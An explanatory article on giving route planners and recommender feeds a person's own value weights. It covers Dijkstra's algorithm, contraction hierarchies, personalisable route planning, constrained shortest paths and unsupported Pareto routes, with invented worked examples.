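# Giving Route Planners and Recommenders a Person's Own Value Weights

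## What does it mean to give an algorithm a person's value weights?

A route planner is software that finds a way to travel from a starting point to a destination. A recommender system is software that picks and orders items for a user, such as the posts in a social media feed. Both give each available option a score and choose by it. The operator usually fixes one goal for the score in advance, such as short travel times in a navigation app, or clicks, likes and viewing time in a feed. Value weights are numbers that change what the score counts by setting how much one unit of each attribute (a measured property of an option, such as travel time or crash risk) adds to the total. Giving an algorithm a person's value weights means computing the score with that person's own numbers.

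Drivers disagree about what makes a route good. Funke and Storandt (2015), in *Personalized Route Planning in Road Networks*, point out that common planners return the quickest or shortest route, although some people would rather save fuel or see more scenery. When they varied the weights on ten attributes for one fixed start and destination, the best routes differed significantly. Tammia, Kämä and Peltonen (2025), in *Adopting Road-Weather Open Data in Route Recommendation Engine*, similarly argue that a single variable such as time cannot represent everything a driver in Finland may want to avoid, such as black ice, heavy snowfall or wind on a bare seaside road.

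### Road networks and shortest paths

Route planners represent a road network as a graph, whose nodes are junctions and whose edges are the road segments between them. Each edge has a cost, such as the minutes it takes to drive, and the cost of a route is the sum of the costs of its edges. The shortest path is the route with the lowest total cost, whatever that cost measures. *On Hierarchical Search and Preference-Based Routing in Transportation Networks* (Proissl, 2023) notes that "distance" in this field need not mean distance on the ground.

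The standard method for finding the shortest path is Dijkstra's algorithm, published in 1959. The program assigns a cost of zero to the start and infinity to every other junction. It then repeatedly settles the unsettled junction with the lowest cost and follows each segment leading out of it. If this reaches the next junction at a lower cost than any route found so far, the program records the new cost and the junction it came from. Once the destination has the lowest cost of the unsettled junctions, its cost is final, and the recorded junctions, read backwards, give the route. Costs must not be negative, since otherwise a later detour could lower the cost of a junction that the program has already settled. *Route Planning in Transportation Networks* (Bast, Delling and colleagues, 2015) reports that, with some preparation of the map beforehand, a program can compute driving directions across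 a continent in milliseconds or less.

The cost in this procedure can be something other than minutes. Funke and Storandt attach a list of costs to every segment, one per attribute, and each request supplies its own list of weights. The program multiplies each cost by its weight and adds the results. This weighted sum is a single number per segment, so Dijkstra's algorithm runs exactly as before. Weighting each segment and then adding up the route gives the same result as adding up each attribute over the route and then weighting the totals, so we can reason about a whole route using just one total per attribute.

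### An example with four routes

Imagine a driver who can reach the same address by four routes. In this invented example, time is in minutes and risk is in points, with more points for a more dangerous drive. The cost of a route is

cost = time + w × risk

where w is the number of minutes the driver would give up to avoid one point of risk. A hurried driver would give up half a minute (w = 0.5) and a cautious driver three minutes (w = 3).

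| Route | Time | Risk | Legal? | Cost for the hurried driver | Cost for the cautious driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 10 | yes | 20 + 5 = **25** | 20 + 30 = 50 |
| B | 26 | 6.5 | yes | 26 + 3.25 = 29.25 | 26 + 19.5 = 45.5 |
| C | 30 | 2 | yes | 30 + 1 = 31 | 30 + 6 = **36** |
| D | 17 | 9 | no, it needs a prohibited turn | excluded | excluded |

So the hurried driver gets A and the cautious driver gets C, from the same map and the same measurements. Route C takes ten minutes longer than A and has eight fewer points of risk, which makes 1.25 minutes per point. Anyone with a w above 1.25 does better with C than with A, and anyone below it does better with A. (B does not win for either driver, and it would not win at any other w, which is a limitation of weighted sums.)

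The number w is a trade-off rate, the ratio of the weight on risk to the weight on time, and only this ratio affects the choice. Proissl uses weights that add up to one, so the cautious driver's w of 3 becomes a weight of 0.25 on time and 0.75 on risk. The weighted sums for A, B and C are then 12.5, 11.375 and 9, a quarter of what they were, so their order stays the same. Proissl shows that the two ways of writing the weights give the same shortest paths for every w of zero or more. Weights that add up to one can also describe a driver who puts all the weight on risk and none on time, which no finite w can do.

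The ratio also depends on the units, so "safety counts for 75%" means very little until one knows what a unit of safety is. *Scalable Unsupervised Multi-Criteria Trajectory Segmentation and Driving Preference Mining* (2020) notes that weights of 0.7 on travel time and 0.3 on the number of intersections show that a driver cares more about time only if the two costs are on an equal scale. If someone measured travel time on the invented routes in seconds and kept the cautious driver's weights of 0.25 and 0.75, the costs would be 307.5 for A, about 394.9 for B and 451.5 for C, and the cautious driver would get the most dangerous legal route.

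### The same sum in a ranking

A ranking is a list sorted by score. A route planner uses only the top item, while a feed shows the list in order for as far as the user scrolls. Sorting the three legal routes by cost gives A, B, C for the hurried driver and C, B, A for the cautious one. Feeds usually put the highest score first instead of the lowest cost, but the order is the same if the score is the negative of the cost.

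The For You feed on X (formerly Twitter) works on this principle. X describes a post's final score as a weighted combination of predicted engagements, which are a model's estimates of how likely the user is to react to the post in various ways. In August 2026 the company released more of the code, including the weights, according to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post about the code, finds a weight of 0.5 on a like and 0.004 on each second of viewing. The ratio is 125 seconds of viewing per like, which has the same form as the driver's minutes per point. The blog post warns against reading this as the rate at which users trade one for the other, because how much each term contributes in practice depends on the model's scaling and the spread of its predictions. The algorithm also makes five adjustments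 after computing the sum.

Unlike in the driver's case, the weights in such a feed are the company's, although the predictions are about the individual user. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, an analysis of an earlier release in 2023, found a high weight on predicted negative feedback such as "not interested in this tweet". A user could therefore improve the feed by clicking that button, but this changes only the model's predictions about the user, not the formula. More explicit controls would have been better, according to the analysis, and some now exist. DiResta and Kramer (2026), in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand*, introduce MySky, a feed for the social network Bluesky that lets users see and change how it ranks posts.

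### Weights, constraints, goals and norms

People call several different things preferences, and software has to treat them differently. A weight is a preference that determines how much of a good value on one attribute makes up for a bad value on another. *An Extensible and Personalizable Multi-Modal Trip Planner* (Liu, Fritz and Klenk, 2019) describes a planner for walking, cycling, driving, taxis and public transport that expresses weights in dollars. Its example user, Alice, would pay 20 dollars to save an hour and one dollar to avoid one recorded crime along the route, so she would drive three minutes longer to avoid one crime. She also counts an hour of walking as three hours of driving, which implies that she would walk only one minute longer to avoid a crime. A real person who gave the same answers might not agree with that implication.

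A hard constraint is a condition that an option must meet, regardless of its other merits. Another user in the same paper, Bob, refuses to enter any neighbourhood with more than fifteen crimes in the last month, and would pay 25 cents to avoid each crime. Crime is therefore both a limit in his request and a price below that limit. Liu and colleagues write constraints in linear temporal logic, a formal language for conditions on sequences of states. The planner drops partial trips that break a constraint during the search, and returns a failure if no trip meets them all.

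The prohibited turn on route D needs this treatment. D is both faster and less risky than A, so without the ban no positive weights on time and risk could make A the better choice, and the hurried driver would get D with a weighted total of 21.5. A penalty for the turn could be outweighed by other factors, and if it were below 3.5 minutes, the hurried driver would still get D. Funke and Storandt prohibit a kind of road outright by setting its weight to infinity. Bast and colleagues describe a graph in which roads are the nodes and only feasible turns connect them, so route D is not in the graph. They remark that most experimental studies ignored turn restrictions, and GraphHopper, a routing company, announced support for them across its routing services only in 2020.

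Users can also express most of what they want as constraints. *A Crowd-enabled Solution for Privacy-Preserving and Personalized Safe Route Planning* (2021) defines the best route as the safest one within a distance that the user sets, so the user doesn't have to specify how many metres a unit of safety is worth. The method rates a route by its least safe stretch rather than its average, because even a short stretch of dangerous road can put a traveller at risk.

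A goal is a result the trip should achieve, such as arriving by six. In a Lisbon survey of 150 people cited by Liu and colleagues, almost half had some constraint on their travel time, for instance on when they left for work. A higher weight on time does not express such a goal, because it would push the driver towards faster roads even with an hour to spare. Suppose the cautious driver sets off at 5:35. Only route A gets there by six, so the program should choose A despite the driver's w of 3. But the goal doesn't fix the departure time, so a good program would also consider leaving at 5:30 and taking C. Bast and colleagues describe such requests as a separate problem, in which the program looks for the earliest arrival or the latest departure when travel times change over the day.

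An unstated norm is a rule of acceptable conduct that a person takes for granted and so leaves out of a request. The numbers for route A would be the same if it cut through a hospital's ambulance entrance, and few drivers would think to forbid that. Liu and colleagues attribute part of the failure of existing planners to preferences about things the planners do not model, such as not walking through an unsafe area at night. Their own planner includes one common-sense rule that users need not state. It never has anyone drive a car after cycling or taking public transport, presumably because the car would still be at home. The designers had to think of this rule, and the planner would lack any rule they did not think of.

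### The separate tasks

The formula for the four routes is one line long, but most of the work lies outside it, including measuring the attributes. *Safest Nearby Neighbor Queries in Road Networks (Full Version)* (2021) treats this step as out of scope and assumes every road already has a safety score. Liu and colleagues compute a score in which each crime within a chosen radius of a point adds at most one unit, and the amount shrinks to zero at the edge of the circle. A larger radius makes a street look more dangerous, though neither the street nor the user has changed. Tammia and colleagues had to extensively clean and combine more than 2,300 attributes from 1,814 weather stations to get something a driver would recognise, such as visibility.

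The program also needs w, which can be stated by the driver or estimated from past trips. Errors in w can be hard to distinguish from errors in measurement. If the data listed route A's risk as 5 instead of 10, the cautious driver's cost for A would be 35, just below C's 36, and the program would recommend A. It would also recommend A if the measurements were right but it used a w of 1 instead of 3. The driver sees the same bad advice in both cases, but the first error requires correcting the risk data and the second requires correcting w.

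Researchers understand computing the best option better than the other tasks, but even a perfect computation can choose only among existing roads. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) tested safety-weighted walking routes on 3,000 pairs of start and end points. The weighting had a limited effect on short trips, apparently because the street networks offered few distinct alternatives, and a larger effect on longer ones. Routes improved in proportion to the extra walking a person accepted.

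Finally, someone has to decide which options to exclude regardless of the weights. Traffic law already excludes route D, and Liu and colleagues made the decision for their users in the case of the car left at home. In a feed, filters exclude posts alongside the ranking. X published its weights in August 2026 but, according to Business Standard, withheld the systems that predict whether a post could break its rules, so that people could not use the code to get around them.

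## Can navigation software compute a different best route for each person?

Yes, Dijkstra's algorithm finds the best route for any personal weights, as long as none of them is negative. But it takes seconds on a map of a whole continent. Methods that answer in under a millisecond do part of the work in advance, using the same weights for everyone. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to prepare a map before they know a person's weights.

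Funke and Storandt call the task of finding a route for each user's own weights personalised route planning. They write the costs of a segment e as a vector c(e), with one number for each of d attributes, and the user's weights as a vector α. The weighted sum for the segment is then α · c(e), and the best route is the path p with the lowest total

Σ α · c(e), summed over all segments e in p.

The vectors c(e) describe the roads and are the same for everyone, so only α is personal. α can differ between trips by the same person. Dibbelt, Strasser and Wagner (2015), in *Fast Exact Shortest Path and Distance Queries on Road Networks*, give the example of someone who wants the quickest route in the morning but a safe and fuel-efficient one home.

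### Dijkstra's algorithm with two sets of weights

An invented map has a start S, a destination T and two junctions between them, P and Q. Each segment is one-way and has a cost vector of minutes and risk points. The hurried driver, who would give up half a minute to avoid one point of risk, has α = (1, 0.5). The cautious driver, who would give up three minutes, has α = (1, 3).

| Segment | Cost vector (minutes, risk) | Cost for the hurried driver | Cost for the cautious driver |
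|---|---|---|---|
| S to P | (4, 3) | 5.5 | 13 |
| S to Q | (7, 1) | 7.5 | 10 |
| P to Q | (1, 1) | 1.5 | 4 |
| P to T | (5, 4) | 7 | 17 |
| Q to T | (7, 1) | 7.5 | 10 |

For the hurried driver, the program gives S a total of 0 and follows the two segments out of it, which puts P at 5.5 and Q at 7.5. P has the lower total, so the program settles P and follows the segments that leave it. Reaching Q through P gives 5.5 + 1.5 = 7, which is less than 7.5, so the program replaces Q's total and records that the route to Q goes through P. Reaching T from P gives 5.5 + 7 = 12.5. The program then settles Q at 7. Reaching T through Q would give 14.5, so the program keeps 12.5, and the route is S–P–T, with 9 minutes and 7 points of risk.

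For the cautious driver, the same steps put P at 13 and Q at 10. The program settles Q first and reaches T at 20. It then settles P, but going from P to T would bring the total to 30, so the best route is S–Q–T, which takes 14 minutes and has 2 points of risk. Neither driver gets the third route, S–P–Q–T, which takes 12 minutes and has 5 points of risk.

Personal weights add fairly little to the time needed to compute a route. Funke and Storandt ran Dijkstra's algorithm on a map of Germany with 21.7 million nodes. An average request took 7.9 seconds with one attribute and 12.4 seconds with 64. With ten attributes, computing the weighted sums took about a third of the time. The search was slow mainly because it visited about 11 million nodes per request, so a much faster method has to visit far fewer.

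### Why precomputed shortcuts depend on the weights

A widely used way to visit fewer junctions is a contraction hierarchy, described in *Personal Routes with High-Dimensional Costs and Dynamic Approximation Guarantees* (Funke, Laue and Storandt, 2017). Before any request arrives, the program removes the junctions from the map one at a time. If the shortest way between any two neighbours of the junction being removed leads through that junction, the program adds a shortcut between them with the same total cost. At the end it puts all the junctions back and keeps the shortcuts. A junction's level is its place in the order of removal.

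For each request, one search runs forwards from the start and another backwards from the destination. Both move only to higher-level junctions, and the shortcuts guarantee that they can still find a shortest path. If major junctions have higher levels than minor ones, the searches soon leave the side streets and skip most of the map.

Preparing the map in advance makes route requests much faster. *Customizable Contraction Hierarchies* (Bläsius, Buchhold and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, lists times for a standard test map of Western Europe. Dijkstra's algorithm took 2.36 seconds per request. A contraction hierarchy for travel time took 109 seconds to prepare and then 0.11 milliseconds per request.

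But the program can decide whether a shortcut is necessary only if each segment has a single cost, which requires a fixed α. Suppose it prepares the invented map for the hurried driver and removes Q first. Going from S to T through Q costs 15, while S–P–T costs 12.5, so the program adds no shortcut. Going from P to T through Q costs 9, while the direct segment costs 7, so it adds none there either. If the cautious driver then asks for a route, neither search will visit Q, because Q has the lowest level. The program returns S–P–T at a cost of 30, although S–Q–T would cost 20. This happens even if the program recalculates the cost of every segment for the cautious driver, because there is no shortcut from S to T to represent S–Q–T.

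A separate hierarchy for every α would solve this, but each one takes time to prepare and space to store. Farhan and Koehler (2026) note in *Optimized Customizable Route Planning in Large Road Networks with Batch Processing* that separate structures for many sets of costs quickly need too much memory. Programs can also repair an existing hierarchy after a change, but this is efficient only when very few costs change, such as after a road closure, and a new α changes the cost of nearly every segment.

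### Recalculating the shortcuts for each request

Two methods separate the layout of the roads, which rarely changes, from the costs, which change often. Customisable route planning divides the map into cells and places shortcuts between the nodes on the border of each cell. Customisable contraction hierarchies remove junctions one at a time, as before, but connect all the remaining neighbours whatever the costs are. In both methods, the program does this slow step once for everyone. When it receives a set of costs, it runs a second step, called customisation, which calculates the costs of the shortcuts, building up from the shortest to the longest.

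On the invented map, removing Q now always creates a shortcut from S to T. For the cautious driver, customisation gives this shortcut a cost of 20, the cost of going through Q. It also lowers the cost from P to T from 17 to 14, the cost of going from P to T through Q. The program then checks the route from S to T through P, which costs 13 + 14 = 27, and keeps the 20. For the hurried driver, the shortcut starts at 15 and drops to 12.5, the cost of going through P. The same set of shortcuts now gives both drivers the right answer.

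Such methods were developed mainly for live traffic, but they also suit costs that differ between users. *Customizable Contraction Hierarchies* (2014), the paper that introduced the second method, gives an example from computer games. A player's unit must not drive around a building that the player has not seen yet, so every player needs separate costs. *Nearest-Neighbor Queries in Customizable Contraction Hierarchies and Applications* (2021) reports that both methods are in use in industry, and lists personalised costs among the features that depend on fast customisation.

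For a single request, however, customisation usually takes too long. It processes the whole map, while Dijkstra's algorithm stops once it has found the best route to the destination. In the tests by Bläsius and colleagues on the map of Western Europe, the quickest form of customisation took 4.1 seconds on one processor thread. Dijkstra's algorithm would have found the route in 2.36 seconds without any preparation. Customisation is faster overall from the second request with the same α, because each further request takes only 0.3 milliseconds.

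Using 16 threads cut the same customisation to 0.58 seconds, about a quarter of the time one Dijkstra search took. But that occupies 16 threads for one person's route, and Funke and Storandt object that a server also has to store the result for each user. On a smaller map, covering the Stuttgart region with about 110,000 nodes, customisation took 20 milliseconds on one thread. A service for one city could therefore repeat it for every request, although Dijkstra's algorithm is also fast at that size.

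Better engineering has not removed this limit. In April 2026, Farhan and Koehler still described customisable methods as ineffective when each request has its own costs, because customisation generally takes more work than a search without any preparation. The methods do work when many requests share the same costs and there are few enough customised versions of the map to keep in memory. An app could therefore customise the map once for each of five fixed profiles, such as "cautious" or "cheap", but not for each of millions of users who set their own α.

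### Shortcuts with several cost vectors

Funke and Storandt solved this by storing more than one cost vector per shortcut. Users may prefer different ways between the same two junctions, so the program keeps the vector of every way that someone might prefer. When a request arrives, the program multiplies each vector by α and uses the lowest result. It does this only for the shortcuts that the search reaches, whereas customisation has to go through all of them.

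The simplest version uses a k-path cover, a set of nodes that includes at least one node from every path of k different nodes. On the invented map, S and T form a 3-path cover, since there are only two other nodes. The program connects neighbouring cover nodes with shortcuts, and gives each shortcut one vector for every path between its two nodes that passes through no other cover node. The shortcut from S to T gets (9, 7), (12, 5) and (14, 2). The hurried driver's weights turn these into 12.5, 14.5 and 15, and the cautious driver's into 30, 27 and 20, so each driver gets the same route as before. On a real map, the program searches normally around the start and the destination until it reaches cover nodes, then continues on the much smaller network of shortcuts.

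The lists of vectors can become very long, because the number of paths between two nodes can grow exponentially with the size of the network. The program therefore deletes vectors that are not the best for any α. Some of these are easy to find. For example, if a shortcut has the vectors (2, 1) and (16, 6), the program can delete (16, 6) because (2, 1) is better on both attributes.

The vector (12, 5) on the invented map is a harder case, because neither of the other two is at least as good on both attributes. However, mixing 40% of (9, 7) with 60% of (14, 2) gives (12, 4), which has the same time as (12, 5) and less risk. Nobody can drive a mixture of two routes, but for any α the mixture's weighted sum is an average of the two routes' weighted sums. At least one of the two routes therefore has a weighted sum no higher than that of (12, 4), which is no higher than that of (12, 5), so deleting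 (12, 5) doesn't make any driver's route worse. Route B in the earlier example failed to win for any w for the same reason. Funke and Storandt prove that this works for d attributes, using mixtures of up to d vectors.

Testing every possible mixture would take too long, so the program picks the vectors that are best on one attribute, or on two attributes combined, and tests the rest against those. This can leave some useless vectors in the list, but it never removes one that a user needs. The program can also delete a whole shortcut if a route through a third node is always at least as good.

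Funke and Storandt applied the same idea to the two customisable methods and called the results personalisable contraction hierarchies and personalisable route planning. In the first, they stopped removing junctions after about 99% of them, because removing more took up more memory and made the requests slower. The second divides the map into cells and applies the first method inside each cell. On the map of Germany with ten attributes, using one processor core, they measured these times:

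| Method | Time per request | Speed-up over Dijkstra's algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Dijkstra's algorithm | 8,275 ms | 1 |
| k-path cover with deletion of vectors | 378 ms | 22 |
| Personalisable contraction hierarchies | 164 ms | 50 |
| Personalisable route planning | 128 ms | 65 |

Customising the map again for each request was at most twice as fast as Dijkstra's algorithm, and at most four times as fast after tuning for this purpose.

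The paper's introduction claims a speed-up of more than 50 and memory use below 5% of the earlier k-path method's, but the tables show that neither figure holds in every test. The speed-up falls as the number of attributes grows. With 64 attributes, personalisable route planning took 612 milliseconds per request, only 20 times faster than Dijkstra's algorithm. The memory figure comes from the smallest map, of the Stuttgart area, where deleting useless vectors left 4.8% of all vectors. On the map of southern Germany 52.1% remained, and on the map of all Germany 64.3%. Funke and Storandt had used smaller values of k on the larger maps, which leaves shorter lists and fewer useless vectors. Even so, deleting vectors for Germany took about two hours.

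The ten attributes in these tests were distance, travel time, climbing, the distances on large, medium and small roads, fuel cost, electricity use, the number of segments (a sign of how curvy a road is) and quietness. Safety was not included, but the method treats all attributes alike, so crash risk could be an eleventh, though adding it might slow the program down. Funke and colleagues point out that attributes that tend to agree, such as time and distance, are easier to handle than attributes that conflict, such as time and quietness. If the safe roads on a map are often the slow ones, more vectors will be the best choice for somebody, and the lists will be longer.

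### Improvements since 2015

In the same year, Dibbelt and colleagues published a simpler method that shrinks the map using only its layout. Their program first removes dead ends, which matter only to trips that begin or end there. It then replaces each chain of nodes that have only two neighbours with a single shortcut, because a driver on such a road has no turn to choose. Finally, it removes some nodes with three neighbours, which reduces the number of nodes without adding segments. With eight attributes, a request on a map of Germany took 80 milliseconds instead of 2.9 seconds, after 35 seconds of preparation. They calculate that this method beats customisation if the weights change at least once every eight requests.

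Their results also show that the speed-up depends heavily on the map. On maps from OpenStreetMap, the method was about 28 to 58 times faster than Dijkstra's algorithm. On maps of Europe and the United States from other sources, it was only 6 to 9 times faster. OpenStreetMap draws a curve as many short pieces, so 71% of the nodes on its map of Germany have exactly two neighbours, compared with 19% on the other map of Europe. The more of these nodes a map has, the greater the advantage of a program that skips them over one that visits them all. Funke and Storandt tested only on OpenStreetMap, because the alternatives either had just two attributes or had restrictive licences, so their speed-ups might also be smaller on other maps.

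Funke, Laue and Storandt later improved both the preparation and the requests. For the preparation, they found a simpler way to test whether a path is the best one for some α, so that ordinary contraction hierarchies can handle more than three attributes. The program guesses an α and runs Dijkstra's algorithm with it. If the tested path is best, the program keeps its shortcut. If another path is best, the program rules out every α for which that path is better than the tested one, and guesses again from the remaining values.

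On the invented map, the program might test S–P–Q–T at one minute per point of risk. Dijkstra's algorithm finds that S–P–T has a lower combined total of time and risk than S–P–Q–T, as it does at every rate below 1.5 minutes per point. The program then tries three minutes per point and finds that S–Q–T has a lower total than S–P–Q–T, as it does at every rate above two thirds of a minute per point. These two ranges cover every possible rate, so S–P–Q–T is never the best route and needs no shortcut.

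To speed up requests, Funke and colleagues let the user accept a slightly worse route. The program sorts the vectors of each shortcut so that the first few represent the whole list well, and it can calculate how large the error could be if it stops reading early. With ten attributes, this made requests more than 100 times faster than Dijkstra's algorithm. The accepted increase in the route's weighted total is 0.01% in the paper's summary but 0.1% in its introduction. For a total of 30 minutes, even 0.1% is less than two seconds.

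Such an error seems harmless because people know their own weights only roughly, and an exact answer for a guessed α has little advantage over a nearly exact one. Funke and colleagues doubt that a user can say whether travel time matters two or three times as much as the price of fuel. They also doubt that users would care about the difference between a route that takes 34 minutes and costs 0.96 euros and one that takes 32 minutes and costs 0.97 euros.

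A more recent approach uses one customised map to speed up many different searches. A* is a version of Dijkstra's algorithm that estimates the remaining cost from each junction to the destination and tries the most promising junctions first. It still finds the best route as long as the estimate is never too high. Bläsius and colleagues propose taking these estimates from a customisable contraction hierarchy. For example, the hierarchy can ignore the cost of turns while the A* search includes it.

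The same trick should work for personal costs of the form time + w × risk. This cost is never lower than the travel time alone, so a single hierarchy for travel time would give a valid estimate for every driver. On the invented map, the quickest way from S to T takes nine minutes. That is fairly close to the hurried driver's cost of 12.5 but less than half of the cautious driver's cost of 20, so the estimate would guide the cautious driver's search less well.

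### What apps and open routing engines let users set

By 2015, one processor core could find an exact personal route across Germany in a little over a tenth of a second. Consumer apps offer much less personalization. Funke and Storandt observed at the time that Google Maps and Bing Maps let users forbid toll roads or motorways, but not trade them off against other factors. The main manual settings in Google Maps, Apple Maps and Waze are still yes-or-no switches, such as those for avoiding tolls and motorways. A driver can't use a switch to specify that they would pay a three-euro toll to save twenty minutes but not to save two.

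Apps also show alternative routes, which a cautious driver can choose from by eye. According to Funke and Storandt, these routes are usually meant to look different from the best one and be nearly as good by the same fixed measure. On the invented map, S–Q–T takes 14 minutes and S–P–T takes 9, so an app that judges routes by time might never show S–Q–T, the route the cautious driver wants.

Google Maps also suggests fuel-efficient routes when they take about as long as the fastest one. This trades time against fuel, but Google decides how many extra minutes a litre of fuel is worth. In 2021, Google said Maps would also improve safety by preferring routes with less hard braking if the arrival time was about the same. As of 2025, none of the three apps had a setting for how much time a user would give up for safety. Waze can also take past trips into account, and Google's Ask Maps accepts questions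 in ordinary words, but neither feature lets the user set a weight.

Computing costs may be part of the reason. Funke and Storandt's fastest method took 128 milliseconds per request, while a request on a map that rates roads the same way for everyone took about 0.14 milliseconds in tests by Bläsius and colleagues. The comparison is rough because the maps and machines were different, but it suggests that a personal route takes hundreds of times more computation. That would be a serious expense for a service with millions of users, but would matter much less to someone who runs a routing program for a city or a cycling club.

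Such people can use open-source routing engines, which are programs that anyone can install and run on OpenStreetMap data. GraphHopper lets a request include its own cost model. The cost of a segment is

distance / (speed × priority) + distance × distance influence.

In GraphHopper, priority is a factor applied to each kind of road. With a priority of 0.5 on motorways, each minute on a motorway counts as two. Distance influence is the number of seconds added for each kilometre. At 30 seconds per kilometre, a route of 10 minutes and 10 kilometres ranks equally with one of 11 minutes and 8 kilometres. GraphHopper's fastest mode cannot take a new weighting with each request because it relies on contraction hierarchies, so users who want one need a slower mode.

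Valhalla, another open engine, calculates each segment's weight during the search. Users can rate their willingness to take motorways or toll roads from 0 to 1, and cyclists can do the same for hills. In openrouteservice, walkers can give more weight to green or quiet streets. These settings are much closer to a personal α than a switch is, although the engine's designers still decide how a motorway setting of 0.3 translates into minutes.

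A weight on safety needs risk data as well as an adjustable formula. OpenStreetMap records the type, surface and speed limit of many roads, but not how often people crash on them. A cautious GraphHopper user could give fast roads a low priority as a rough substitute, but this could easily steer them away from motorways, which are fast but have no junctions or oncoming traffic. To use the cautious driver's weight of three minutes per point, someone would first have to add a risk figure to every segment of the map.

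## What can weights express, and when are limits or priority orders needed?

Weights can express any preference that trades one attribute for another at a constant rate, such as three minutes for each point of risk. They work poorly when a driver has only 27 minutes, refuses to make an illegal turn or dreads one particular junction. Limits and priority orders can express such things, though a program may then need much longer to find the best route.

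### Why no weight selects route B

The three legal routes in the earlier example were A (20 minutes, 10 points of risk), B (26 minutes, 6.5 points) and C (30 minutes, 2 points). All three are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other legal route is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. B, for instance, is safer than A and faster than C.

But B never has the lowest cost. Its cost is below A's only if 26 + 6.5w < 20 + 10w, so w must be above 1.71. Its cost is below C's only if 26 + 6.5w < 30 + 2w, so w must be below 0.89. No w meets both conditions. B comes closest at w = 1.25, where its cost is 34.125 and A and C tie at 32.5.

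Weights miss B because it is worse than a mixture of A and C, which is the same reason Funke and Storandt could delete useless vectors. On a graph of risk against time, the mixtures of A and C form a straight line. At 26 minutes, that line is at 5.2 points of risk, and B is above it at 6.5. *An Extension of the Non-Inferior Set Estimation Algorithm for Many Objectives* (2017) explains that weights miss every option of this kind, however many attributes there are. In the standard terms, which *ParetoChat* (2026) uses, A and C are "supported" and B is "unsupported".

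This is no loss to a driver who would give up the same number of minutes for every point of risk, because A or C is always better than B for that driver. B suits people whose rate changes. Suppose a driver would give up two minutes per point until the risk is down to 6.5, but only half a minute per point below that. Moving from A to B is worth seven minutes to this driver and adds six. Moving on to C is worth 2.25 minutes and adds four, so the driver should choose B. It seems natural to care less about each further point once a route is fairly safe, and a single w cannot represent that.

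Options like B may make up the majority of Pareto-optimal solutions in problems with whole-number choices, such as whether to use a road, according to *A simple and efficient dichotomic search algorithm* (2019). *A Multi-objective Perspective on the Cable-Trench Problem* (2023) describes similar cases in planning a cable network. The cheapest plan can depend on the prices of cable and trenches, but some good compromises between the two are not the cheapest at any prices.

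### Limits on time or risk

A time limit can select B. If the driver asks for the least risky legal route within 27 minutes, the planner picks B because C is too slow and A is riskier. Limits can find every Pareto-optimal option, as *An adjacency-based algorithm for computing all extreme-supported non-dominated points* (2026) notes, whereas weighted sums can miss some. To get any Pareto-optimal route, the driver could set the time limit to exactly the time that route takes.

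Sacharidis, Bouros and Chondrogiannis (2017), in *Finding The Most Preferred Path*, study a limit that many drivers could easily state. The driver wants to spend as little time as possible on unfamiliar roads, but the whole trip may take at most, say, 30% longer than the fastest route. In their example, the fastest route takes 10 units of time, 9 of them on unfamiliar roads. The limit is therefore 13 units, and the best route within it takes 13, with 7 on unfamiliar roads. No weight would select this route. It beats the fastest route only if each unit of time on unfamiliar roads adds a penalty of at least 1.5 units, but it beats a third route, which takes 14 units with 6 on unfamiliar roads, only if that penalty is at most 1.

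Finding the best route within a limit is called the constrained shortest-path problem. It is harder than the ordinary problem because the best whole route need not consist of the best parts. The invented map from S to T, used earlier to explain Dijkstra's algorithm, has three routes:

| Route | Minutes | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| S–P–T | 9 | 7 |
| S–P–Q–T | 12 | 5 |
| S–Q–T | 14 | 2 |

If the driver must arrive within 13 minutes, the least risky route is S–P–Q–T. It reaches junction Q after 5 minutes with 4 points of risk. But the least risky way to Q is the direct road from S, which takes 7 minutes and has 1 point. Dijkstra's algorithm keeps only the least risky way to each junction, so it would discard S–P–Q, the start of the best route. It would then reject S–Q–T as too slow and choose S–P–T, with 7 points of risk. *On Constrained and k Shortest Paths* (2024) gives a similar example with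 a limit on delay.

The program therefore has to keep several entries per junction. At Q it needs both (7, 1) and (5, 4), since neither is better on both attributes. On a large map, the number of entries can grow exponentially. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in time that grows only moderately with map size.

*Resource Constrained Pathfinding with Enhanced Bidirectional A\* Search* (Ahmadi, Raith and colleagues, 2024) describes how programs keep the search manageable by discarding entries as early as possible. The program first calculates the least time from every junction to the destination. From Q to T this is 7 minutes, so the entry (7, 1) would lead to a trip of at least 14 minutes, and the program can drop it. It also drops an entry if another one at the same junction is at least as good on every attribute. It searches from both ends and lets each search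 use only half of the limit. An earlier program with similar rules left several cases with a single limit unsolved after five hours. Ahmadi and colleagues improved the rules and report speed-ups of more than a hundred times over the best existing methods.

Sacharidis and colleagues also search backwards from the destination first, then use the results to guide a forward search. On a map of New York with about 264,000 nodes, their program took about a second per request when the driver had 500 familiar areas, and much less with 200 or fewer. They point out that contraction hierarchies cannot speed up this search. Shortcuts that store several cost vectors would not help either if the program had deleted the vectors that no weights select. On the invented map, for example, Funke and Storandt's method deletes (12, 5), the route that the driver with 13 minutes needs.

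One quick approximation is to keep the weighted sum and adjust w until the route fits the limit. With the 27-minute limit, any w below 1.25 gives A and any w above it gives C, which is too slow. The program would return A, with 10 points of risk, although B has 6.5. Other approximation algorithms guarantee a result within a chosen margin of the best, and *Faster Approximation Algorithms for Restricted Shortest Paths in Directed Graphs* (2024) is part of a long effort to speed them up.

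A program can also show the driver a set of Pareto-optimal routes. A driver who sees A, B and C side by side can pick B without stating a weight or a limit. However, the number of such routes can grow exponentially with the size of the map (Muhammetkulyyev, Salzman and Wongpiromsarn, 2026, *Approximate Multi-Objective Search Under Rulebooks*). Existing methods therefore return a smaller set in which every omitted route has a close substitute. With a margin of 5%, for example, B could replace a route that takes 26.5 minutes with 6.4 points of risk.

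### A ban, a penalty or a priority

Route D takes 17 minutes with 9 points of risk but needs a prohibited turn. Suppose the program adds a four-minute penalty for the turn instead of excluding D. For the hurried driver, with a w of 0.5, D's total is 25.5 and A's is 25, so the program chooses A, a legal route. For a driver with a w of 1.25, D's total is 32.25 while A and C both total 32.5, so the program sends this driver through the prohibited turn.

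It would do the same for anyone with a w between 1 and about 1.29. This doesn't happen to the cautious driver, whose w is 3, because C's total is only 36 and D's is 48. So whether the penalty works depends on how a driver feels about risk, which has nothing to do with how they feel about the law.

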